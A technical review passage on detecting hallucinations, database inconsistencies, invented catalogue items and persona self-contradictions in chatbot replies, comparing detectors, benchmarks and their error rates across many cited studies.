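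How well a detector performed on other models' errors depended heavily on which model generated its training errors. On OpenDialKG, the detector trained on Llama 2 13B's errors scored 0.977 on that model's errors and 0.651 on other models' errors. The detector trained on Claude 3 Sonnet's errors scored about 0.90 on both Sonnet's errors and those of other models. On ReDial, it did better on other models' errors (0.907) than on Sonnet's (0.834).

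Sonnet's errors were harder to catch, particularly the wrong names. On ReDial, F1 for entity errors was 0.533 for those written by Sonnet and 0.977 for those written by Llama 2 13B. Errors from larger models generally made better training data, though size doesn't explain everything. On OpenDialKG, the hardest errors to detect overall came from Mixtral 8×7B, the smaller Mixtral model.

The direction of transfer also matters for the mixtures. Detectors trained on the three larger models averaged 0.937 on the smaller models' errors, while those trained on the three smaller models averaged 0.841 on the larger models' errors. The second case applies to a company that upgrades its dialogue system to a larger model but keeps its old detector.

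Later results suggest that detectors can transfer between generators much better. In *HalluPeer*, new generators hardly changed F1 on the first of three tasks. Scores changed most on the second, but generally by no more than 0.05. That study tested reviews of research papers, which are much longer than chat replies, so the comparison is only rough.

The style guide did not help detectors transfer to new generators. Detectors trained on data made without the guide scored 0.867 on other generators' errors, compared with 0.846 for those trained on data made with it. The best result, 0.878, came from mixing data made with the guide. The comparison did not include a mixture made without the guide, which might have scored higher. Training on data made by HaluEval's method gave 0.760.

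### Replies from another collection

Detectors also lost accuracy when applied to a different collection, even though the error patterns stayed the same. This table shows the mean F1 of detectors trained on a single generator's data.

| Trained on | Tested on OpenDialKG | Tested on ReDial | Tested on SalesBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDialKG | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.863 |
| ReDial | 0.869 | 0.932 | 0.878 |
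| SalesBot | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.963 |

On an unfamiliar collection, the average was 0.867, and mixing generators lowered it slightly to 0.858. Xie and colleagues conclude that an existing detector is a strong alternative to prompting for a new task. That holds against the average prompted model, but Mistral Large scored 0.835 without any training data. A company without good example replies of its own could reasonably start with a well-chosen prompted model.

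It is unclear whether the style guide helps here. In the paper's summary, detectors trained without it average 0.824, below the full method. In the detailed results, they outperform the full method on all six transfers and average 0.889. The two sets of figures may come from different test errors, since errors written without the guide were slightly easier to catch.

### The authors' limits, and newer models

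Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may not match performance in production. People chose the error patterns and may have missed some. Each pattern also supplied the same number of errors, although real systems may make some errors far more often than others. Xie and colleagues also expect fine-tuned detectors to do worse on errors that require a lot of knowledge to catch. This limit applies to many of a booking system's errors, because the detectors had no knowledge base to consult.

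Prompted models have improved since 2024. *HAD* compared newer models on HaluEval's dialogue set, where GPT-4o was right 73.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 77.9%. The best fine-tuned detector, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on other data, reached 84.6%, about seven points above DeepSeek-V3. On HaluEval's general questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 81.8%, ahead of the best fine-tuned detector at 79.9%.

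*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, October 2026) tested a current model, gpt-6-sol, outside dialogue. The model had to find claims that a source text contradicted or did not support. The paper used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated responses that a detector flags and the share of good responses that it passes. A detector that flags everything scores 50% on this measure whatever the share of hallucinated responses, whereas its F1 score rises with that share.

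gpt-6-sol scored 82.7%. Perplexity Decider, a "decision model" that outputs a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text, matched it. Checking all 2,675 responses cost $10.97 with gpt-6-sol and $0.09 with Perplexity Decider, which weakens the argument that a company has to fine-tune a detector to keep costs down.

The larger model, gpt-6-sol, missed 6% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 29% of the good responses. The decision model, Perplexity Decider, missed 32% and wrongly flagged 3%. If 4% of responses were hallucinated, gpt-6-sol would catch 38 of the 40 hallucinations in 1,000 responses and wrongly flag about 276 good ones. Perplexity Decider would catch 27 and wrongly flag about 31.

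## Checking a reply against the database or catalogue

If Pip, the cinema assistant, tells a customer that two tickets cost £18, a program can look up the ticket price, £9, double it and compare, so nobody has to judge whether the reply sounds right. The lookup gives the same answer every time, and staff can see which entry a flagged reply conflicts with.

Before a program can compare a reply with the database, it has to extract the claim from a freely worded sentence and link it to an entry, which is harder than the comparison itself. Lertvittayakumjorn, Bonadiman and Mansour (2021), in *Knowledge-Driven Slot Constraints for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, met this problem when checking customers' requests, such as an order for a cheese pizza with Oreo cookies on top, instead of a system's replies. Their program labels the slots in the request, links each value to the menu and applies rules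 such as which sizes of fries the restaurant sells. It has to link "bbq chicken pizza" to "Original BBQ Chicken Pizza" before it can apply any rule, and 14% of the slot values in their fast-food conversations had no matching entry.

### A conversation as a puzzle

Labruna and colleagues check a whole conversation at once by treating it as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which each blank has a set of possible values and the chosen values must obey rules together. The blanks are all the slot values in the conversation and all the counts of database entries. The rules come from six patterns, which in principle apply to any kind of booking.

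| Pattern | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | A value must be of the right type | A restaurant can be "in the north" but not "in the Indian" |
| C2 | Mentions of the same value must stay the same | A user asks for Italian food, and the system's count is of Italian restaurants |
| C3 | Values of one slot in the same sentence must differ | "We have Thai, Indian or Italian restaurants" |
| C4 | If the conversation says there are none, the database has none | "There are no Thai restaurants" |
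| C5 | If it says there are some, the database has at least one | "We have many Thai restaurants in the north" |
| C6 | If it gives a number, the database has exactly that many | "There are two restaurants in the north" |

Their example is the conversation from the first section in which the system announces three Spanish restaurants instead of two and then offers Beirut, a Lebanese one. The method works as follows:

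1. A language model or a human annotator marks the blanks. The user's request gives x₁ = Spanish, the system's announcement gives x₂ = three and x₃ = Spanish, and so on up to x₁₁ = Lebanese in the last reply.
2. The program turns the patterns into rules for this conversation. C6 requires the number of entries with food = x₃ to equal x₂. C2 requires x₁₁ = x₁.
3. A solver, a general-purpose program for such puzzles, works out the permitted ways to fill the blanks.
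4. The program compares the conversation with these solutions. It matches none of them, because the database has two Spanish restaurants and because Lebanese is not Spanish.

The program then finds the solution closest to the conversation. This solution changes "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish" and "Beirut" to "Taberna". The name has to change along with the food because Taberna is the only cheap Spanish restaurant in the database. The developer gets a list of corrections, but the method doesn't write the corrected reply.

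C2 ties together only mentions of the same value. "Spanish" and "Lebanese" are different values, so the program needs another way to detect that they should match. An experiment that starts from correct conversations can use the original wording to link them, but a live system has no correct version to consult. Tying all mentions of food together would catch the Lebanese restaurant, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever a customer changed their mind.

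### Where the 75.9% comes from

Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 108 conversations from MultiWOZ 2.3, a later version of the booking dialogues that Pan and colleagues used. Half were consistent, and in the other half the researchers had changed slot values at random to break the database rules. Each conversation came with its own small database of relevant entries.

| Who marked the blanks | What the solver checked | Accuracy |
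|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Whole conversation | 91.6% |
| Human annotators | One turn at a time | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | Whole conversation | 75.9% |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0% |

The fully automatic version, which used GPT-4o, got about 26 of the 108 conversations wrong, compared with 9 when people marked the blanks. The researchers attribute most of its errors to this extraction step. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better, but the rules limit the method's accuracy on this test to about 92%. Checking one turn at a time misses errors like the offer of Beirut, which can be detected only by looking at earlier turns.

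GPT-4o marked the blanks in two passes, using the second prompt to correct the output of the first. The final prompt covers only area, food and price, not names, so the automatic version could miss an invented restaurant, the error the paper gives as its main reason for concern.

The test was also favourable to the detector because the inserted errors broke the kind of rule that the solver checks. The researchers had also removed about 10% of the original conversations as inconsistent, using the solver and manual inspection to find them, which may have removed some of the solver's false alarms in advance. Accuracy on a balanced test also does not show how well the detector would work in use. If it makes mistakes equally often on good and bad conversations, and 4% of a company's conversations are bad, then in 1,000 conversations it would find 30 of the 40 bad ones and raise about 230 false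 alarms.

Labruna and Magnini (2024) used the solver to grade GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction*. They blanked out 768 values in 131 restaurant conversations and had the model fill them in from a database of up to nine restaurants. Only 15% of the completed conversations satisfied every rule. The rule on exact counts (C6) was the hardest to satisfy, and without it the share rose to 21%. The 2026 paper repeated the test with 950 conversations, and GPT-4o and o1 both reached 14%.

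The 85% failure rate partly reflects the test's design, so it is not an estimate of how often booking systems get conversations wrong. In 56 of the 131 conversations, the solver found no way to fill the blanks that satisfied all the rules, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which always filled in something, scored zero on them. On the other 75, about 27% of its versions were consistent. The model also had to fill in the customer's requests as well as the system's replies, which a real booking system does not do. In one conversation in the paper, the customer asks for European food and the system replies that there is none, although the database lists a European restaurant. The same reply would have been correct if the model had filled in a request that nothing in the database matched.

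### Building a database from the text

The constraint method needs a database to start with. TeQHallu, the system that Vukovic and colleagues tested on DiaHalu's task-oriented dialogues, builds one. It relies on the fact that language models are good at writing SQL, the standard language for storing and retrieving database records. The model first gives a direct verdict on the text, as any prompted detector does. It then goes through five prompts:

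1. It writes queries to find out which tables and columns the database already has.
2. It checks which facts from the source text are already there.
3. It adds the missing facts, creating new tables where necessary.
4. It reads the reply and writes queries for the facts needed to check it.
5. It receives the query results and its first verdict, and keeps or changes that verdict.

In an example from question answering, the source lists the cost of adding a second floor to a house as $100 to $300 per square foot, and sometimes as much as $500. According to the reply, the average cost cannot be determined from the source. The query returns the stored prices, and the model flags the reply because the information was available.

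The dialogues in DiaHalu come without a database, so TeQHallu builds one from the conversation itself. If the dialogue system invents a price early on, TeQHallu can record that price as a fact, and a later reply that repeats it will pass the check. On DiaHalu, TeQHallu therefore mainly checks whether a conversation is internally consistent.

The table shows how the method changed the verdicts of three models on the 210 dialogues, 75 of which contain hallucinations. The counts and accuracy are calculated from the published precision and recall.

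| Model | Method | Flagged | Correctly flagged | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Direct | 31 | 23 | 43.4 | 71% |
| | TeQHallu | 90 | 48 | 58.2 | 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Direct | 45 | 27 | 45.0 | 69% |
| | TeQHallu | 75 | 43 | 57.3 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct | 198 | 73 | 53.5 | 40% |
| | TeQHallu | 73 | 43 | 58.1 | 70% |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, precision rose from 37% to 59% and recall fell from 97% to 57%. The model produced 30 fewer correct flags and 95 fewer false alarms. This is an improvement on a judge that had flagged nearly everything, and the F1 of 58 is above the always-flag baseline of 53.

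With GPT-4, the method instead nearly tripled the number of flags, which raised F1 by 15 points but lowered accuracy. All three models ended up flagging between 73 and 90 dialogues, close to the true number, whether they had started with far too few or far too many. So part of TeQHallu's effect is to correct how often a model flags dialogues. A company could get some of the same effect by adjusting the cut-off on a detector that outputs a score.

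Even with TeQHallu, Gemini 2.5 Flash would be hard to use where errors are rare. If 40 of 1,000 dialogues contained errors, it would find 23 of them and wrongly flag about 213 good dialogues.

Vukovic and colleagues also tried using one large database built from MultiWOZ instead of a small one for each dialogue. F1 fell from 58.1 to 56.8, which they attribute to information from other dialogues making the check too strict. Judging by the percentages, however, the difference is one missed hallucination and one extra false alarm, which is too small to need an explanation. There was also little reason to expect a gain, because only 87 of the 210 dialogues take their topics from MultiWOZ, and the models that wrote them never saw its database. Looking up an invented hotel in an unrelated list of hotels can't show whether it fits the conversation. A fair test of a full database would need conversations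 from a system that had used it.

TeQHallu is closer to a prompted detector with well-organised notes than to a true database lookup. When the researchers relied only on matches between database entries, F1 on RAGTruth was 40, compared with 62 for the direct verdict and 71 for the full method. The database was also missing some of the information from 15% of the 150 source texts checked manually.

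The five prompts use about 4,500 to 9,700 tokens of input per reply (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 800 to 1,800 for a direct verdict. Running them one after another also adds delay, and the direct verdict seems to need a sixth call. A booking company already has a database, so it should be able to skip the three prompts that build one and run only the two that write the queries and judge the results.

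### Matching a suggestion to the catalogue

Recommendation seems ideal for lookup, because a suggested film or product is either in the catalogue or not. Traditional recommender systems choose from a list of known items, but a language model can suggest items that do not exist. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (2025) lists this among the new problems that such models bring.

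A system can also suggest a real item that is unavailable. *Collaborative Retrieval for Large Language Model-based Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) separates all the items a user may mention from the smaller catalogue the system may recommend from, such as the films on one streaming service. Invented films and unavailable ones both fail a lookup in the service's catalogue, so telling them apart requires a second, wider list.

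The simplest way to match titles is to clean up the text and look for an identical entry. In *Retrieval, Scoring, and Decoding Shape Performance and Stability in LLM-based Conversational Recommendation*, Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026) do this with ReDial's 6,924 films, converting titles to lower case, standardising the characters and removing trailing punctuation. A title that still has no match gets no credit. In tests where the model must choose from a list of candidates, a film from outside the list gets none either, even if it is in the catalogue. This is sensible for scoring recommendations, but it treats an invented film and an unusual spelling of a real one as the same failure.

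Changing the matching rule can affect the measured hallucination rate more than changing the model does. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, labelled 201 suggested films, businesses and toys by hand and compared the labels with the results of several matchers. Net bias is the share of items that a matcher finds in the catalogue minus the share that the person found there, so a positive bias understates the hallucination rate and a negative bias overstates it.

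| Matcher | F1 | Net bias, all items | Net bias, toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything as in the catalogue | 0.782 | +0.358 | +0.526 |
| Identical text after standardising characters | 0.656 | −0.313 | −0.423 |
| All the words of one title appear in the other | 0.857 | +0.144 | +0.282 |
| Similar words and similar length | 0.755 | −0.229 | −0.372 |
| Language model picks from eight candidates | 0.904 | −0.040 | −0.013 |

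(The two word-based rules also accept close matches, with a similarity of at least 90 out of 100.)

Requiring identical text found only half of the items that were in the catalogue. A rule based on similar length misses *Se7en* when the catalogue lists it as "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)". The rule about shared words, which Ravikumar describes as the most common choice, accepts too many titles, because a short catalogue entry matches any longer title that contains its words. When run over the whole toy catalogue, it counted 94% of the sampled toys as real, while a person found that only 49% were.

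Most of this doesn't show in the F1 column. Counting everything as in the catalogue scores 0.782, higher than two of the real matchers, because most of the test items are in the catalogue. Similarly, flagging everything scores well on a test made up mostly of hallucinations.

Ravikumar's preferred matcher was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which received eight possible entries and picked the one that referred to the same item, if any did. Its bias is low partly because some of its errors cancel out. It wrongly accepted 8 items and wrongly rejected 16. Such errors have little effect on an estimate of the overall rate, but a detector has to be right about each reply, and on toys this matcher was wrong about 22% of the time.

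### How often recommenders invent items

Ravikumar used that matcher to check suggestions from Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received the last 30 items in a user's history and suggested ten more without seeing the catalogue. Between 0.6% and 2.7% of the suggested films were missing from the catalogue, compared with 12% to 39% of the local businesses and 49% to 61% of the toys. This is probably because films appear all over the internet under well-known titles, while an obscure toy's name may appear only on a shop's own page.

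These suggestions were based on purchase and viewing histories instead of conversations. *SRBench* (2026) also used such histories, and the rate there was generally low but reached 17% to 18% for some models given only five earlier items.

Ravikumar also had the models rate their confidence in each suggestion. The average rating ranged from 67 to 86 out of 100, while the share of suggestions in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Dropping the lowest-rated suggestions reduced the hallucination rate by at most 1.65 percentage points, so a model's stated confidence cannot replace looking the item up.

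There is less evidence from conversations. In *Rank-GRPO*, Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2025) used film requests from Reddit and required the model to give each film's title and release year. They report that without fine-tuning, models often name films that are outside the catalogue or do not exist. After they fine-tuned three small models on example lists drawn only from the catalogue, more than 99% of the models' suggestions were in it.

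*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) tests eight open-weight models as shopping assistants that can search the catalogue of a simulated shop with 10,000 products. Another model plays the customers. The paper's checker extracts each concrete claim from a reply. A program compares numbers with the prices, stock and cart contents, and a language model compares descriptions with the product's catalogue entry.

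Error rates on numbers ranged from 1.1% to 4.5%. Error rates on descriptions ranged from 5.0% to 6.3% for six of the models, but were 23.6% for GPT-OSS 20B and 25.2% for Qwen3 30B. The study counts invented products as unsupported descriptions, so it has no separate rate for them. The description scores also depend on the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratings the researchers did not check against human labels. Still, the gap between numbers and descriptions suggests that an assistant with a search tool will more often misdescribe a real product than misquote its price.

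A company can also prevent invented items instead of detecting them. *MACS* (Huang, Beygi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping assistant whose language model interprets the request and writes the reply but can't choose products from memory. Every product comes from an SQL query that applies the customer's budget and excluded brands. If fewer than three products qualify, the system drops the least important requirements, but never the price limit or excluded brands, and tells the customer which ones it dropped. This should keep invented products out of the results, but the model still writes the accompanying text and could give the wrong battery life for a real laptop.

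### What a lookup cannot settle

The database has no entries for opinions. If Pip calls *The Glass Orchard* a lovely film, a program can only look for a rating or review that might support the remark. A lookup doesn't help with irrelevant replies either. After the lookup, TeQHallu's F1 on these replies was still zero with GPT-4 and had fallen from 24 to 11 with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A lookup also can't verify facts about the wider world that aren't in the database. The cinema's database doesn't list car parks, for example, so the detector can't use it to check a reply about parking. The company can add parking to the database or have the system decline such questions. To check replies about other missing facts, the detector needs another source, such as a web search.

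The database can be incomplete or wrong. If a new Thai restaurant is missing from it, the false reply "There are no Thai restaurants" still satisfies C4. Huang and colleagues found entries in their catalogue with "New" or "Recertified" in the brand field instead of the manufacturer's name. Because of these errors, a customer who had excluded HP could still have received an HP laptop, so the team also checked the product's title. Larger catalogues offer more to check against, but their data isn't necessarily cleaner. *RealWorldShop* (2026) uses records of 3.28 million real products to check a recommendation's category, price, attributes and delivery terms.

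Extracting product names remains the weakest step. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), the extraction program found a name in only 75% of the free-text laptop recommendations, and it could miss even one as plain as "Dell XPS 13". These failures distorted a comparison between two ways of asking for advice. Choosing from a numbered list seemed to beat free text by 16.9 percentage points, but the gap was only 1.4 points on requests where the program could read all the free-text answers. All the numbered choices in that comparison were valid. A developer can apply the same method to a booking system by having it output each item's catalogue number along with the reply, so that the detector doesn't have to work out which item the text refers to.

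## Detecting self-contradiction and inconsistent personas in chit-chat

A detector can check whether a chatbot is consistent by comparing each new reply with the persona its developers wrote and with what it has already said about itself. This check is possible even when there is no database entry to look up, such as when a chatbot says it is a vegetarian.

### Comparing a reply with one sentence at a time

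The usual tool is natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence bears on another. There are three possible answers:

- Entailment: if the first sentence is true, the second must be too. "I have a dog" entails "I have a pet."
- Contradiction: the two can't both be true. "I have a dog" contradicts "I have no pets."
- Neutral: the first sentence leaves the second open. "I have a dog" leaves open whether the speaker drives.

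Suppose a chatbot has a three-line persona and tells a user, "I had a great steak with my brother on Sunday." The detector pairs this reply with each persona line, and an inference model estimates the probability that the two contradict each other. The probabilities here are made up.

| Persona line | Label | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| I am a vegetarian. | Contradiction | 0.96 |
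| I have one sister. | Neutral | 0.12 |
| I work in a bakery. | Neutral | 0.01 |

The reply's score is the highest of the three, 0.96, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags the reply and can point to the line about being a vegetarian. If the detector averaged the scores instead, it would get only 0.36 and miss the error. It then scores the reply against the chatbot's earlier turns in the same way, in case the chatbot has already said that it spent Sunday alone.

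Taking the highest score produces more false alarms in longer conversations. If the model wrongly flags 1% of consistent pairs as contradictions, and its errors are independent, a consistent reply that follows 30 earlier sentences has a 26% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.99³⁰).

### Dialogue NLI and DECODE

Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) set out this method in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* and built training data for it, called Dialogue NLI. They needed new data because a model trained on sentences about photographs labelled only 47% of their test pairs correctly.

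"Dialogue Natural Language Inference" used sentences from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers played characters. Annotators reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog), and a program matched the triples to lines of conversation. Rules then labeled pairs of sentences. Two sentences with the same triple counted as entailment. For contradictions, the rules changed the relation ("like" to "dislike"), the item ("short" to "tall") or a number (three sisters to four). Unrelated facts, such as owning a car and having pets, counted as neutral.

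This gave 310,110 training pairs. The best model was right on 88% of the test pairs, and on 92% of those whose labels human annotators had confirmed. Always choosing the most common label would get about 35%. However, another model that was given only one sentence of each pair got 52% of the confirmed pairs right, so some labels can be guessed without comparing the two sentences.

Some of the rules are also doubtful. They treat two previous jobs as a contradiction, although many people have been both a waiter and a teacher. Welleck and colleagues define contradiction broadly, to include any pair of statements that the same character is unlikely to make, such as that they look forward to a basketball game and that they dislike sporting events.

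One study used a contradiction-detection model to choose between a chatbot's candidate replies, moving a reply down the list if it contradicted the chatbot's persona. In 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot, the share of replies that people marked as contradictory fell from 23% to 19%. Adjusted for how strict each rater was, the share fell from 25% to 16%.

*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduces DECODE, a collection of 17,713 contradictory dialogues and as many consistent ones. Crowd workers wrote the contradictions by adding one or two lines to an existing conversation so that the last line contradicted something earlier, and they marked the lines it conflicted with. The test set contains only clear cases, because the researchers kept only contradictions that three more people all accepted. About a third of those they checked failed,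 even though the writers had contradicted themselves on purpose.

### Turn by turn or the whole conversation

Nie and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa in two ways. Let uₙ be the reply and f the model's probability of a contradiction:

turn by turn: score = max f(uᵢ, uₙ), over the same speaker's earlier turns uᵢ

whole dialogue: score = f([u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁], uₙ)

They tested both on DECODE and on 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which ended with the chatbot contradicting itself. They also deleted the contradicted turns from the DECODE dialogues, so that the right answer was always "no contradiction". The table shows accuracy as a percentage.

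| Detector | Written by people | Chatbots | Contradicted turns deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn by turn | 93.2 | 84.7 | 78.4 |
| Whole dialogue | 96.9 | 70.0 | 34.4 |

The whole-dialogue detector did better than the turn-by-turn detector on data like its training data, but much worse on other data. It still flagged 66% of the dialogues after the contradicted statements were removed. It had apparently learned what people tend to write when asked to contradict themselves, which is another case of shortcut learning. The turn-by-turn detector is less prone to this but still flagged 22% of the dialogues.

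Large language models have since changed how contradictions are detected. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) describe a checker that splits each reply into separate claims and compares them with a source text and with claims it accepted from earlier turns. They tested it without a source text on 250 contradictory and 250 consistent chatbot dialogues. They also tested a version that received the full conversation, and compared both versions with a plain prompted judge. The table shows F1 as a percentage, and the always-flag baseline is calculated from the even split.

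| Model | Claims only | Claims and full conversation | Plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| Always flag | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Every model did better with the full conversation. Lewis and colleagues give the example of a speaker who mentions a brother living out of town and later a brother living in the city. In isolation, these claims could be about two brothers, but the conversation makes clear there is only one. This result is compatible with the earlier one, because a prompted model has not been trained on DECODE and so could not have learned its quirks.

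GPT-5, a 2025 model, did best as a plain judge. It caught 87% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 8% of the consistent dialogues. The judges of 2024 did far worse on DiaHalu's chit-chat, but DiaHalu also includes false facts and irrelevant replies. If 40 of 1,000 replies were contradictions, GPT-5 would catch 35 of them and raise about 77 false alarms.

### From written contradictions to a chatbot's own

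Nie and colleagues also ran their detectors on every chatbot reply in the 764 conversations, instead of only the last one. The conversations contained 8,933 utterances, of which 381 (4.3%) were contradictions. The turn-by-turn detector found 74% of them (about 283), but only 24% of its flags were correct, so it also raised about 900 false alarms. Its F1 was 36%, compared with 8% for flagging everything, but that is still too low for blocking replies automatically. Contradictions may also be rarer in ordinary use, because the researchers told some of the workers to goad the chatbots into contradicting themselves.

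The gap between detectors' accuracy on human-written and chatbot-written dialogue was wider for later chatbots. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, collected replies from eight chatbots to follow-up questions about something the speaker had already said. Three people judged each reply, which gave 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent ones. A turn-by-turn detector trained on DECODE was right on 95% of human-written examples but only 54% to 66% of the chatbots' replies, where guessing gets 50%. A detector trained on the other chatbots' contradictions reached 69% to 80% on a chatbot not included in its training data.

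Two differences help to explain the drop. First, chatbots sometimes contradict themselves within a single reply. One said that it had been to a place, and then that the place was in a country it had never visited. For seven of the eight chatbots, at least 8% of the sampled contradictory replies had this flaw, compared with none of 200 written by people.

Chatbots' contradictions are also less clear than people's. In one conversation, someone asks a chatbot how a promising job interview went, and it replies that it must have done well because "they called me back to set up an interview". The reply is a contradiction if it refers to the same interview, but makes sense if it refers to a second one. When at least one person saw a contradiction in a chatbot's reply, the other two agreed only 30% of the time, compared with 78% for human-written replies. So some of the detector's apparent errors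 are replies that people also disagree about.

A detector that is unreliable on single replies can still be useful for comparing chatbots, because many of its mistakes average out. Across the chatbots Nie and colleagues tested, the detector's average score correlated at 0.81 with the rate at which people found contradictions. But the comparison stops working once developers use the same detector to choose the replies. When the researchers did so with one chatbot, the share of replies the detector flagged fell from 29% to 1%, while the share people judged contradictory fell only from 32% to 26%.

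### Hard cases

The persona in the steak example doesn't rule out a brother, so the detector should accept a response that mentions one and flag only a later conflict, such as "I only have a sister." *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) handles this by storing each claim in a graph and marking whether the property can have several values at once, like hobbies, or only one, like age. A different value can be a conflict in itself only if the property is limited to one value.

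A speaker who says "I am a vegetarian" and later "I've started eating meat again" contradicts the earlier statement, but is openly updating it. Shil and Samui filter out such legitimate revisions before counting contradictions, while *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (2024) counts a change in attitude as a self-contradiction. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026), which tests how well models keep track of a user's traits, separates changes backed by evidence from those caused by a passing mood or pressure.

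Whether a change of mind counts as a contradiction depends on who is speaking. Customers can change their minds, and their latest request should count. But a chatbot with a fixed vegetarian persona breaks that persona if it says it has started eating steak, even if it announces the change.

An inference model that takes jokes literally may flag "I'm so hungry I could eat a horse" as contradicting a vegetarian persona, even though the joke is no evidence that the speaker eats meat. Shil and Samui label each claim as a statement, advice or a hypothetical, and compare only claims with the same label. The hypothetical "If I ate meat, I'd order the steak" is therefore not compared with the statement "I'm vegetarian", but a joke fits none of the three labels. A judge that reads the whole conversation should be more likely to recognise a joke.

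Some contradictions appear only when two earlier turns are combined. Suppose the chatbot says that its sister is a year older than it is, then that she has just turned 30, and later that it is 35. The last statement is compatible with either of the others alone, so comparing turns in pairs will not find the error. Welleck and colleagues explicitly exclude such cases. A similar problem arises when a user asks "Do you eat meat?" and the chatbot answers "Never." The turn-by-turn detector takes only the chatbot's turns as input, and "Never" cannot be interpreted without the question. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture reasoning across speakers.

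*PICon* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by having a language model compare each reply with all the earlier ones. It also defines contradiction more narrowly than Welleck and colleagues do, excluding preferences and personality because real people are often inconsistent about them. For example, an extrovert may prefer to stay at home. The narrower definition is safer for a detector that blocks replies, because the broader one would flag many replies that are merely surprising.

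### Persona consistency over long conversations

More recent work mostly measures how well a language model keeps to a persona over dozens of turns. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, had three small open models play a chat partner, a student and a mental-health patient in conversations of 10 to 60 turns. A larger model, Llama 70B, then judged each line. Let J be 1 if the judge finds two texts consistent and 0 if not, P the persona, and r₁ to r_T the speaker's replies:

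persona-to-line = (1/T) × Σ J(P, rₜ)

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ minᵢ J(rᵢ, rₜ), for t from 2 to T and i < t

Taking the minimum serves the same purpose as taking the maximum in the turn-by-turn detector, because one conflict makes the whole reply inconsistent. A third measure uses questions about the persona, such as whether the speaker enjoys crowds, and checks after each turn whether the answers implied by the conversation still match the persona.

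The next table gives the scores for open-ended chat. The last column shows how often the judge agreed with human raters, who agreed with each other 71% of the time on chit-chat.

| Measure | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | Judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-to-line | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 75% |
| Line-to-line | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 94% |
| Questions | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 50% |

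Llama 8B almost never contradicted its own earlier lines, but 38% of its lines didn't fit its persona. A detector that compared replies only with earlier turns would have missed nearly all of these mismatches, so a company that has written a persona should give it to the detector.

The 94% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every reply was consistent by this measure and a judge that always answered "consistent" might agree with people almost as often. The line-to-line measure scored 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for several raters, and the persona-to-line measure scored 0.50. The question-based measure matched people only half the time on chit-chat, but 72% of the time for the student and 78% for the patient.

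Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 8B with the persona-to-line score as its reward. The score rose by 58.5% on open-ended chat, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. As with DECODE, the same measure was used for both improvement and evaluation. Human raters also found the new dialogues more consistent, but they rated only 10 of them. The researchers add that their measures may penalise a character who changes their mind for good reason.

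PICon instead uses a language model to question the persona, starting with 10 questions about age, work and family, followed by 40 that build on the answers. It also looks up factual claims on the web and repeats the opening questions at the end. The self-consistency score is the harmonic mean, as in F1, of the share of questions that got a real answer and the share of replies that contradicted nothing earlier. A chatbot therefore can't score well by avoiding questions, since one that answered only 10% of them and never contradicted itself would score 0.18.

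Kim and colleagues gave the same interview to eight groups of ten personas and to 63 real people. No group matched the real people on a combined measure of self-consistency, agreement with outside facts and stability on repeated questions. The two lowest-scoring groups used models fine-tuned to play personas, while the top three relied on prompts or retrieved text. Fine-tuning a chatbot for a persona therefore does not guarantee that it will stay consistent with that persona when questioned.

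In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied seven models and found that they kept to their personas less as a dialogue went on, especially when they also had a task to complete. Their replies came to resemble those the same models gave without a persona. This is a particular concern for a sales assistant, which has to stay in character while following instructions.

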